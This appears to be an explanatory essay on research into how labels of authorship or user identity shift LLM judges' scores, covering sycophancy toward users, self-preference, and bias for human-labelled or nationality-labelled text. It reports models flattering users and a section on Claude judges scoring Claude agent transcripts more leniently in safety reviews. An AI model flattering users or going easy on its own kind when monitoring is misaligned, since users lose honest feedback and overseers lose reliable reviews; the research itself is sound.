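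Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, argue that standard questionnaires on political bias partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to suit the presumed asker. In April 2026 they gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from American opinion surveys and changed only the asker's stated identity. On the 500 most partisan questions, with no identity given, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans 70–77% of the time. This fell to 14–43% when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican and rose to 85–93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Measured by the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's voters, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left.

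The researchers then asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. When the user stated no identity, the models picked the Democratic answer 75% of the time, not far below the 87% for the self-described progressive. When the researchers asked who the user was likely to be, 94% of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic, and many cited the multiple-choice format as a clue.

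This is strong evidence that a stated identity changes the answers, but weaker evidence about how much of the default lean is accommodation. A model that really leaned left, and also shifted its answers toward conservative askers' views, would produce much the same pattern, because it would already mostly agree with a progressive asker. Such a model might also attribute its own answer to an asker it knows nothing about.

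Törnberg and Schimmel note that the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for a conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80). But there are only six models, and if a conservative asker brings them all to roughly the same place, those that start furthest from it must move the most. The researchers also tried a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American" as askers. Each shifted answers from the default less than a tenth as much as the conservative did, so the default doesn't seem to depend heavily on the model picturing an academic. Törnberg and Schimmel leave open whether the lean would survive a truly neutral prompt, and doubt that such a prompt is easy to define.

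The rerun of the feedback test offers a rough check on whether GPT-5.4-mini assumes that the user wrote an unlabelled text. If it did, "I wrote" should have changed little and "I did not write" should have made its comments clearly less positive. Instead, "I wrote" had the larger effect, with a positivity score of 79.5% compared with 45.6% for "I did not write", where 50% means no change. In that test, at least, GPT-5.4-mini seems to have treated an unlabelled text more like a stranger's than the user's. The request to "comment briefly" may have looked like an exercise, and another model or a more personal request could give a different result.

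A researcher can borrow the questions Törnberg and Schimmel asked their models, showing the judge the unlabelled text and asking who probably wrote it. Asking in a separate call keeps the question from affecting the score. A model's account of its own assumptions isn't always reliable, so it is safer to also add a condition that rules out the user as the author, such as "I don't know who wrote this."

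### Separating ownership from liking

A better test pairs each claimed author with each user opinion, whereas Sharma and colleagues varied the two one at a time. In the first sentence of the request, the user attributes the text to themselves, a colleague, or someone unknown. In the second, the user says "I like it", "I dislike it", or nothing relevant.

*Towards a science of evals for sycophancy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that adding any text to a prompt can change a model's answers for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. The versions without an opinion therefore still need a second sentence, a placebo such as "I opened it today", to keep the requests similar in length and form.

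This makes nine versions of each request. Here are invented average scores out of 10 for one set of texts:

| | "I like it." | "I opened it today." | "I dislike it." |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I wrote this." | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| "A colleague wrote this." | 6.9 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| "I don't know who wrote this." | 6.6 | 6.1 | 5.2 |

When the user gives no opinion, politeness to an author in general is the score for the colleague's work minus the score for the unknown author's (6.4 − 6.1 = 0.3), and deference to this user is the score for the user's work minus the score for the colleague's (7.0 − 6.4 = 0.6). Agreement with a stated opinion is the score when the user says they like the colleague's work minus the score when they say they dislike it (6.9 − 5.5 = 1.4).

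The score rises by 1.4, from 6.1 for a text with no known author to 7.5 for one the user introduces with "I wrote this. I like it." In the table, 0.3 of that gap comes from having a known author, 0.6 from the author being the user and 0.5 from the user liking the text. A simpler test that compared only these two conditions might count the whole gap as flattery.

The measure of deference is the easiest of these to interpret, because any gap is unjustified. The measure of politeness is harder to interpret, because a text that nobody claims might well be worse, so some gap could be justified. The measure of agreement has a similar problem, because a reader's opinion is some evidence of quality.

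To allow for this, the researcher can attribute the same opinions of the colleague's text to another reader. Suppose the model gives the text 6.7 when that reader likes it and 5.9 when that reader dislikes it, a gap of 0.8. If the user and the other reader are equally qualified, the remaining 0.6 of the 1.4-point gap seen when the user gives the opinions is deference to the user.

The most informative request may be "I wrote this. I dislike it." Agreeing with the user would lower the score, while flattery would raise it, because an author who criticizes their own work may be hoping for reassurance. In the table, the user's liking a text adds 0.5 whether the user or a colleague wrote it, but disliking it subtracts 0.9 from the colleague's text and only 0.5 from the user's. If the judge gave less weight to authors' opinions of their own work, liking would also have a smaller effect on the user's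 text, so the results suggest that the judge is reassuring the user.

### Does the judge still notice mistakes?

Average scores can't show whether flattery makes a judge less useful. A judge that adds 0.6 to everything the user writes still ranks the user's drafts correctly, but one that adds points mainly to bad drafts doesn't. Telling them apart requires texts of known quality.

One way is to take sound proofs and plant a single serious error in a copy of each. Suppose two judges, P and Q, give identical scores to a colleague's proofs but treat the user's differently:

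| | Sound proofs | Flawed proofs | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colleague's, both judges | 7.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| User's, judge P | 8.4 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| User's, judge Q | 7.9 | 6.1 | 1.8 |

On average, both judges score a proof 0.6 points higher when it is attributed to the user rather than the colleague. P still separates sound proofs from flawed ones equally well. Q adds 1.1 points to the user's flawed proofs and only 0.1 to the sound ones, which is enough for the average flawed proof to reach a pass mark of 6. Q is therefore less likely to catch mistakes in the user's work than in the colleague's.

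The arguments in the 2023 test contained planted errors. But feedback positivity measures only which of two comments is more positive, so it can't show whether an assistant stopped mentioning the error when the user claimed to be the author. A test could measure this directly by asking the judge to list the faults it finds and counting how often the planted error appears under each label. This would also help distinguish a kinder tone from a changed assessment.

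Texts of known quality also guard against the opposite mistake. A judge that gives every text a 5 has no label effect but is useless, and a harsh judge isn't necessarily accurate. In *FIGS*, a system prompt that stressed accuracy made all eight models less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them significantly more likely to fail by being cold.

### Would a person call it flattery?

In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object that studies of sycophancy seldom ask people what they perceive as sycophantic. They argue that sycophancy is behaviour meant to win human approval, yet researchers measure it with invented users, challenges such as "Are you sure?" and other models as graders. None of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceive sycophancy, and the only one that used human raters asked them about overall performance. Batzner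 and colleagues recommend narrower terms, such as "agreeableness bias", for results obtained without people.

Several studies have since asked people to rate chatbots' sycophancy. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had 877 participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In one study, chatbots instructed to be agreeable and flattering averaged 4.09 out of 5 for sycophancy, compared with 2.70 for chatbots instructed to challenge the user. A repeat with new conversations gave averages of 3.94 and 2.92.

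Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, showed about 1,000 people replies ranging from critical to gushing. As intended, people perceived more sycophancy as the replies became more gushing, but their trust was highest somewhere in the middle.

Both teams also tried language models as raters. The models reliably told more sycophantic replies from less sycophantic ones, but their ratings differed from people's. In the study by Rehani and colleagues, human raters scored the two kinds of chatbot 1.0 to 1.4 points apart, while models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored them 2.0 to 2.4 points apart. A model can therefore replace human raters in judging which of two replies is more flattering, but not in judging how flattering a reply would seem to a person.

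These participants were bystanders, and many of the replies were deliberately sycophantic. People may notice sycophancy less when it is directed at them. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. When Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with GPT-5.4-mini, those given the version with the accuracy prompt rated it less respectful and less satisfying than those given the ordinary version rated theirs. Ratings of the ordinary version did not differ significantly from ratings of versions instructed to flatter.

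So users' impressions can't replace the paired test. A user who gets 7.0 for an essay can't know that a colleague would have got 6.4 for the same words, and may think the score is fair. The paired test can detect the 0.6 difference even if no user would notice it.

Batzner and colleagues are still right that such a score doesn't show how people perceive the feedback. The studies with human raters covered conversations about personal problems, moral questions and conflicts, not essay marking. A researcher could fill this gap cheaply by collecting the judge's written comments on the same essay under "I wrote this" and "A colleague wrote this", removing anything that reveals the label, and asking people which comment flatters the author more. If they can't tell, Batzner and colleagues' narrower term would name the effect better.

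## Do models favour work labelled as their own?

A model can favour text it wrote or text labelled as its own. It may give its own unsigned essay a high score because the essay is good or because the prose is familiar. It may also give another author's essay a high score because the essay is falsely labelled as the model's. A paired test measures the effect of the label directly. The effect of real authorship is much harder to isolate, because text the model wrote differs from other texts in more than its author.

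### Other reasons for a high score

The obvious test has a judge score its own responses and those of other models, and then subtracts one average from the other. As *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out, this mixes bias with quality, since a model that writes better responses deserves higher scores. Its solution is to collect "gold judgments", which stand in for a response's true quality, and to measure

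score the judge gives its own response − gold judgment of the same response.

A judge that is lenient with every model could also produce a positive result, so it makes sense to do the same subtraction for other models' responses and compare the two results.

A familiar style can raise the score too. Language models write by predicting the next word, so a model's own prose is unusually predictable to it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that attributes self-preference to models favouring predictable text. A judge that does this would also favour text by a human who writes the same way.

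Finally, a judge that can't tell which answer is right may appear to favour its own work. Suppose a researcher collects questions that the judge got wrong and another model got right, and finds that the judge prefers its own wrong answer 40% of the time. The judge finds these questions hard, so it may choose a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. If it also prefers a third model's wrong answers 36% of the time on the same questions, only 4 of the 40 percentage points are related to authorship. These numbers are invented, but the proportion is realistic. Chae and colleagues cite a study by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes almost 90% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty.

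### Stories that nobody wrote

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison by having the models choose sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models, most of them from the first half of 2026, the same list of 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a style, a character or a setting. Each model picked the 20 it considered most useful for a single story, and repeated the task to produce 30 selections, or 300 across all the models. The selections differed enough between models that a simple program comparing them could identify which model had made one 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

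All ten models then judged all 300 selections without being told who had made them. They scored each one from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the elements depend on one another) and "tellability" (whether there is a story worth telling). Each model judged each selection three times, for a total of 9,000 runs.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every judge ranked Kimi's selections among the best, so the gap may reflect their quality. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than other models' selections.

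To allow for differences in quality and harshness, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model:

score = β₀ + β_S × own + judge + selector + selection + error.

Here "own" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 if another model did. The judge term measures how generous the judge is overall, the selector term measures how good the selecting model's selections usually are, and the selection term measures the merits of the particular selection. The statistical model is called "mixed effects" because it treats these three terms as random draws from bell curves and β_S as a single fixed number. Suppose the average score is 4.5, a judge scores 0.5 points above average, and its selections are 0.8 points better than average. Without self-preference, the judge should give its own selections about 5.8. If it gives them 6.0, the extra 0.2 counts towards β_S.

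With all ten judges, β_S was 0.181, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.23. Chae and colleagues then removed Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which barely distinguished between selections. On every dimension, at least 81% of their scores fell on two adjacent numbers. Without these two judges, β_S was 0.003, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

Llama and Mistral made so much difference because the other judges thought their selections were poor, while these two scored their own about the same as anyone else's (the gaps were +0.04 and −0.08). The published averages imply that the other eight judges gave these two models' selections about 3.5 and one another's about 4.5. The statistical model predicts that a judge will give a weak selection a lower score. Llama and Mistral didn't mark down their own, which looks like self-preference, but they didn't mark down anyone else's either.

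Dropping inconvenient judges can skew a result, so it is reassuring that Chae and colleagues also analysed all ten, this time letting self-preference vary from judge to judge. The estimate stayed at 0.181, but the interval widened to between −0.08 and 0.44. The standard deviation of self-preference across judges was 0.41, more than twice the average. The experiment therefore gives no clear evidence that models in general favour their own selections, though some may favour theirs and others may do the opposite.

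Chae and colleagues also take the result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, because a model's own choices should be familiar to it even when it didn't write the prose. This slightly overstates the evidence, since a list of someone else's sentences is probably a much weaker cue than a page in the model's own style. A judge could show no preference here and still favour its own essays.

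### Crossing the true source with the stated source

The second experiment tests the effect of belief about who made a selection. Its two-by-two design separately varies who really made the selection and who the prompt says made it, so half of the labels are false.

For each judge, the researchers formed 40 pairs, each with one of the judge's own selections and one by another model. The judge's blind scores for the two had to be within 0.25 points on average and within 1 point on each dimension. The judge then scored each selection separately, with a prompt that described it either as "your own selection" or as coming from "another language model", without naming any model. With 40 pairs, four combinations of true and stated source, three repetitions and ten judges, this took 4,800 runs.

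| Who really made it | "your own selection" | "another language model" | Label effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |

The label changed the score by more than 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and a false label had as large an effect as a true one. If the judges recognized their own selections at all, that didn't stop a label crediting another model from changing their scores.

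The true source made almost no difference, but this is little evidence about whether judges favour their own work, because the matching nearly guaranteed that result. If a judge had scored all its own selections 0.3 points too high in the blind runs, the researchers would have paired them with slightly better selections by other models, and the scores would still have come out equal.

All ten judges scored selections higher under "your own selection". This label effect could be a sensible inference for a strong model, whose work may well be better than another model's, but the ten can't all be better than the group's average. If "another language model" means one of the other nine, the justified gap is zero on average. The phrase might instead suggest an older and weaker model, in which case some of the gap could be fair.

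The label effect was 0.57 for dimensionality and 0.53 for originality, but only 0.29 for coherence. This fits the idea that a label matters less when the judge can check the work, since contradictions between constraints are fairly easy to spot. Tellability fits less well, because it is at least as much a matter of taste as originality but its label effect was only 0.32.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test on 90 research proposals that the same models had written. They had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrite the proposals in a uniform style, then formed 85 pairs with similar blind scores. On a scale from 1 to 10, labelling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 points, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. The label therefore also affects scores for real documents, though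 less than for story constraints. Simple favouritism does not easily explain the lower feasibility scores. Perhaps a judge that sees an idea as more novel also sees it as harder to carry out.

### Does the label raise scores or lower them?

Chae and colleagues compared the labelled scores with the earlier blind scores to find out whether judges reward their own work, penalize other models' work, or do both, because the difference between the two labels doesn't show this. The table shows each judge's results and the gap between its own selections and other models' in the blind runs. Because of rounding, some label effects are off by 0.01 from the difference between the two columns before them.

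| Judge | Own minus others', blind | Change under "your own selection" | Change under "another language model" | Label effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −0.90 | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.21 | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.24 | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.09 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −0.08 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
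| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.52 | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | −0.67 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.86 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.51 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.04 | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Average | +0.18 | +0.15 | −0.28 | 0.43 |

The gap between a judge's blind scores for its own selections and for other models' does not predict its label effect. In the blind runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated its own selections lower relative to other models' than any other judge did. Yet it had the largest label effect, mostly because it gave lower scores when selections were attributed to "another language model".

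Six judges moved significantly in both directions, which is why Chae and colleagues call the bias bidirectional. But they used the blind scores both to match the pairs and as the baseline, which risks regression to the mean. Each blind score averages only three runs, so it is partly luck. A selection picked for its unusually high score will tend to score lower the next time the judge scores it.

Kimi gave its own selections an average score of 4.88 and other models' selections 3.79. To match Kimi's own selections, the researchers needed selections by other models that Kimi had scored unusually high, and some of those scores were probably high by chance. They would have tended to fall if Kimi had scored the same selections again, even without a label. A comparison with the earlier blind scores makes such a fall look like a penalty for other models' work. Grok 4.3 preferred other models' selections,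 so the matching tends to pick those it had scored low by chance, and a rise on the second scoring looks like a bonus for other models' work.

Such drift can't produce the label effect, because each selection was scored under both labels and the drift cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. It can only change how much of the 0.43 counts as a bonus and how much as a penalty.

The published averages give a rough idea of how much. The expected drift is

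(1 − reliability) × (group average − average of the chosen selections),

where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't luck. The paired selections had an average blind score of about 4.77. This is almost exactly what judges gave their own selections overall (4.76), so those should hardly drift. Judges gave other models' selections 4.57 overall, so the ones in the pairs were about 0.20 points above their group's average. If a tenth of the variation is luck, they would fall by 0.02 points. Even if half is luck, they would fall by 0.10. Since they make up half of the runs, the overall average would fall by 0.01 or 0.05 points, which is far too little to explain a bonus of 0.15 or a penalty of 0.28.

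Regression to the mean matters more for individual judges with large blind gaps. If half of the variation were luck, regression could account for about 0.27 of Kimi's 0.39-point penalty and all of the bonuses from Grok and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. If only a tenth were luck, regression would account for about 0.05 points or less in each case.

A bigger concern is that the prompts differed in more than the label. The blind prompt asked the judge to rate 20 constraints chosen from a larger pool. The labelled prompts added that someone had picked them earlier as the most useful for writing a single story. Stating this purpose might raise or lower a judge's scores, whoever made the selection. Consistent with this, Llama's scores fell under both labels and DeepSeek's rose under both, though the smaller of DeepSeek's two rises could be chance.

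The researchers could easily fix this by scoring the same selections again with a placebo label, a version of the added sentence that names no author. Fresh scores would also remove the regression problem. There is strong evidence that judges score a selection higher when told it is their own than when told it is another model's. It is less certain whether they reward their own work, penalize others' work, or both.

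### When the label is a model's name

Chae and colleagues avoided names because a name carries a reputation. If Claude gives a text a higher score when the label says "Claude", it may be favouring itself, or it may have learned from its training data that Claude writes well. Separating these requires several judges and several names. In the simplest account, the effect of a name on a judge is

reputation of the name + own-name bonus, if the name is the judge's.

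The reputation part shows up in the scores of the other judges. Only what the named model adds beyond them is self-preference.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment suited to this question. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post of about 200 words for each of ten titles. All three then picked the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this without labels, with true labels, and with two sets of false labels that swapped the models' names.

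Claude picked its own posts 60% of the time under true labels and 46.7% of the time without labels, a rise of 13.3 percentage points. ChatGPT also picked Claude's posts more often when it saw the name, by 11 points, so only about 2 points of Claude's rise might come from favouring itself. With ten titles, a different choice on one of them can move the result by 10 points.

Gemini picked its own posts 45.3% of the time without labels and 11.3% with true labels, a drop of 34 points. The name "Gemini" also lowered Claude's preference for its own posts by 28.2 points and ChatGPT's preference for its own by 24.2 points. If Gemini favoured its own name at all, the name's poor reputation outweighed that preference. Both Claude and Gemini were mostly responding to the same two reputations, but a researcher who tested only Claude would have found self-preference, and one who tested only Gemini would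 have found excessive modesty.

The ratings moved by at most 12 points on a 100-point scale, much less than the votes, probably in part because a vote forces the judge to choose.

Under one set of false labels, Gemini picked the posts it had written 51.4% of the time when they carried Claude's name, and Claude picked its own 54.2% of the time when they carried ChatGPT's. Saraf and colleagues write that the judges favoured what they believed to be their own work under these labels, but the figures suggest otherwise, since both were choosing posts labelled as a rival's.

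The blind votes also suggest that real authorship matters when there is prose to judge. ChatGPT picked its own posts 50% of the time, Gemini 45.3% and Claude 46.7%. These shares add up to 142%, but they would add up to 100% if the three models had agreed on which posts were best. Quality alone can't explain the difference, but a preference for a familiar style could, and Chae and colleagues removed style. The sample is small, so this is only a hint.

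In these comparisons, it helps to label the same text with each judge's own name and with its rivals' names, as Popov did in October 2026.

### Claude as a judge of Claude

Anthropic uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models' behaviour in safety tests, so a reviewer that is lenient towards Claude could miss misconduct. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report it published with that model in April, describes a paired test for this bias. The judge reads transcripts of an AI agent at work, some of which include unacceptable behaviour such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions, and scores how safe the behaviour is on a ten-point scale. The prompt attributes each transcript either to Claude or to another frontier model. A small Claude model that was not among the judges actually produced all the transcripts, so no judge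 scored its own work.

Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, was measurably more lenient when the transcript was attributed to Claude, especially if the system prompt reminded it that it was Claude. The reminder makes the model's own identity more prominent but doesn't change Claude's reputation, so some of the leniency is probably self-preference. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was less than 0.1 points and not statistically significant.

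Results since then have varied. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, reports that Opus 4.7 tended to favour Claude but finds no significant bias in Mythos 5. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes that model as the first since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, of 0.1 points out of 10. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2.

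A bias of 0.1 points is small next to the label effects that Chae and colleagues found, including the 0.30 points out of 7 for Opus 4.7. The tasks may explain some of the difference, because an agent that gives itself extra permissions has plainly done something wrong, which leaves the label less room to influence the score than it has with a list of story ideas. But a small average can hide large errors. A judge that raised one transcript in fifty by five points and left the others alone would also have an average bias of 0.1. For a safety review, it would be more useful to know how often the label makes the judge pass a transcript it would otherwise have failed.

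All these tests use a written label to say who produced the work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models judge work more leniently when it appears as their own earlier reply, and that this placement can matter more than a stated author. A test that uses only written labels may therefore underestimate how lenient a model is when a user asks it to check what it has just written.

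## How do labels naming humans, AI systems, nationalities and famous authors change scores?

Many authorship labels name a third party rather than the user or the judge. For example, a note may say that an AI wrote a story, or a paper may carry a Nobel laureate's name. In most experiments, models prefer work labelled as human-written, but the size of the preference depends heavily on the judge's task.

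### Queneau or GPT-4?

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same trivial story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used it to compare people with language models. They took 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in the same 30 styles. Then 556 people and 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), read pairs of passages, one by Queneau and one by GPT-4, and picked the one that better captured the style. The passages had no author labels, correct labels, or swapped labels.

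A second study added GPT-4 to the 13 models, and all 14 wrote their own versions of the 30 styles. Each model then judged every version against Queneau's, which produced 17,596 choices. The table shows how often the judges picked the AI's passage.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels | Shift (swapped − correct) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
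| 13 models, GPT-4's passages | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, passages by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

Without labels, people and models were close to evenly split between the passages. With labels, both leaned towards whichever passage was labelled as human-written, and each of the 13 models shifted more than the people did.

The labels in the first study named either GPT-4 or Queneau, a celebrated writer, so his fame could have caused the shift. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with "an award-winning AI" and "a human". Both times, the shift was about as large as before.

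In the second study, swapping the labels changed the judges' choice in 32.5% of cases. Together with the net shift of 25.8 points, this implies that the judges chose the human-labelled passage both times in about 29% of cases and the AI-labelled passage both times in about 3%. In the other two thirds, they chose the same passage both times.

One of the exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e", so it is easy to check whether a version follows the rule. The translation of Queneau's version does, while GPT-4's breaks the rule nine times. The models still picked GPT-4's version 29% of the time with correct labels and 64% of the time with swapped ones. People picked it less often when the labels were swapped, 18% of the time compared with 39%, but with just over 30 people in each condition, this drop could be due to chance.

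The lipogram may be weaker evidence of bias than it seems. A justified label effect should disappear once the judge can verify the work, but the lipogram's rule may not have been easy for these judges to check. Language models are poor at tracking individual letters, and GPT-4o mini praised GPT-4's version for leaving out every "e".

The models also explained each choice, and they often used the same reason to support a different passage after the labels were swapped. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction version when it was labeled as his, but called the same words excessive when it was labeled as an AI's. When a model mentioned rule-following in both of its explanations, the argument supported a different passage after the swap 30% of the time, compared with 9% for arguments about clarity. The models wrote these explanations after choosing, so they show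 how a model justifies its choice but may not reveal what caused it.

### What does swapping both labels measure?

A forced choice with swapped labels measures something different from a change to one label on one text. Let q_A be how good the judge thinks the AI's passage is, q_H how good it thinks the human's passage is, and h how many more points a text gets under a human label than under an AI label. The AI passage's lead over the human one is then

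- with correct labels: q_A − q_H − h
- with swapped labels: q_A − q_H + h.

Swapping the labels changes one passage's lead over the other by 2h, because one gains the better label and the other loses it. Relabelling a single passage would change its score by only h.

How many choices a label changes depends on how close the passages are in quality. Suppose that, without labels, a judge would score the AI's passage 7.1 out of 10 and the human's 7.0, and that a human label adds 0.2 points. With correct labels the human's passage wins by 0.1, and with swapped labels the AI's wins by 0.3. If every pair were like this, a label worth only 0.2 points would produce a shift of 100 percentage points. If the AI's passage scored 8.0 instead, it would win under either labeling and the shift would be zero. We therefore can't tell from the shift of 25.8 percentage points how much a label would add to an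 essay's score.

The same problem affects the comparison between people and models. Haverals and Martin describe the models' bias as 2.5 times as strong as the people's, which is true of the choices. But people may also choose more erratically or differ more in taste, so a label of the same value would change fewer of their choices. Suppose the two passages are equally good on average, a human label adds 0.2 points, and one passage's lead over the other varies randomly along a bell curve. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, swapping the labels shifts choices by 31 percentage points. If it is 1.2 points, the shift is 13. These invented figures are close to the real results for models and people, even though the label is worth the same to both groups in the example.

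This design also cannot separate a reward for human work from a penalty for AI work. Every labelled pair had one human label and one AI label, so a preference for the human-labelled passage could come from either. A researcher could find out by labelling only one passage in each pair.

### Stories and search results

Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora (2026), in *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors*, changed one label on one text. They used three Italian fairy tales that ChatGPT had written in the manner of Roald Dahl, and attributed each to a human, an AI, or a human and an AI together. Four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B) filled in a questionnaire 100 times for each story and label, 3,600 times in all. These are some of the average answers:

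| Question | Human | Human and AI | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it beautiful? (1–7) | 5.34 | 5.25 | 4.92 |
| Is it exciting? (1–7) | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.55 |
| Could it win a literary prize? (1–5) | 3.09 | 2.71 | 2.35 |
| Does it contain body-shaming? (yes) | 65.0% | 62.6% | 62.0% |
| Does it contain violence? (yes) | 33.0% | 29.0% | 30.7% |

The label affected answers to questions of taste but hardly affected answers about what the stories contain. This fits the idea that a judge relies less on the claimed author when it can find the answer in the text. Yes-or-no answers may also hide small changes of opinion.

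The large gap on the prize question could reflect an accurate prediction rather than a bias, because the question asks what a jury would do, and a jury might well reject a story by an AI. That explanation doesn't apply to the "beautiful" question. There, a story credited to a human and an AI together scored almost as high as one credited to a human alone, which suggests that the models marked stories down more for the absence of a human than for the involvement of an AI. The experiment has no blind condition to confirm this, and its 3,600 questionnaires cover only three stories.

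Labels can also affect which sources a model cites. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions from a set of search results and cite the documents they use. Only one document in each set contained the answer. The researchers labelled documents as written by a human or a language model and counted how often the tested model cited the document with the answer.

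In the cleanest version of the test, people had written all the documents and only the labels varied. On one set of 500 questions, Llama 3 8B, from 2024, cited the right document 77.6% of the time when it was labeled human and the others were labeled AI, and 69.6% of the time when the labels were reversed. Reversing the labels lowered the rate from 77.2% to 71.8% for Mistral 7B and from 74.0% to 70.6% for a 2023 version of GPT-4. On a second set of questions, the differences ranged from 9.4 to 14.8 percentage points.

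Like the Queneau study, this test changes the labels on competing texts together. Abolghasemi and colleagues found no consistent pattern when all the documents had the same label, so the contrast between labels seems to matter more than either label alone. The labels also affected the answers less than the citations. GPT-4 answered correctly 78.4% of the time when the right document had the human label and 79.4% when it had the AI label. A model may therefore cite human authors more often even when its answers stay the same.

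### "A person from China"

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models from 2024 or early 2025 (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each write 50 statements of opinion on each of 24 topics, such as vaccination mandates and climate policy. Each model then rated its agreement with each of the 4,800 statements, from 0 to 1, under ten conditions: no stated author, four descriptions of a human author, an unnamed language model, and each of the four models by name. This produced 192,000 ratings.

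When no author was named, the average ratings were above 0.90 for every combination of judge and writer, so models from American, Chinese and French companies mostly agreed with one another's opinions. The main exception was Taiwan's sovereignty, where DeepSeek gave Grok's statements an average of 0.56.

All four judges gave lower ratings when the text was attributed to "a person from China". The drop was largest for DeepSeek, a Chinese model, whose ratings fell by an average of 0.06 compared with the blind condition. Much of the drop came from particular topics, such as international politics (Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza), where DeepSeek's ratings fell by 0.24, Grok's by 0.14 and o3-mini's by 0.03. The researchers saw no such bias on the environment. The University of Zurich's press release on the study, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, mentions reductions of up to 75% on topics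 like Taiwan, but reductions that large are far from typical.

In two cases, the models' explanations suggest that they rated how well an opinion fit the author's country, although the prompt asked whether they agreed with it. DeepSeek scored a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence 0.85 when it was attributed to "a person" and 0 when it was attributed to "a person from China", on the grounds that a Chinese author would be expected to support Beijing's position. Grok scored a case for universal public healthcare 0.95 from "a person" and 0 from "a person from the USA", noting that the proposal doesn't match the American system.

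Germani and Spitale favour this explanation over hostility to Chinese people. General hostility would not easily explain the results on Gaza, where DeepSeek gave slightly higher agreement scores to statements attributed to Chinese authors and slightly lower scores to those attributed to Americans. A better test would attribute statements defending Beijing's position to Chinese authors. The judge's ratings should rise if they depend on how well statements match the views expected of their authors, and fall if the judge has a general bias against Chinese authors. Either result would be a failure, because an author's nationality should not affect whether the judge agrees with a statement.

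Whether the label named a human or an AI made very little difference here. Attributing a statement to a language model lowered Mistral's ratings by less than 0.01 compared with the blind condition, and DeepSeek's and Grok's by even less. Both labels raised o3-mini's ratings slightly, by almost the same amount.

### Merge or test?

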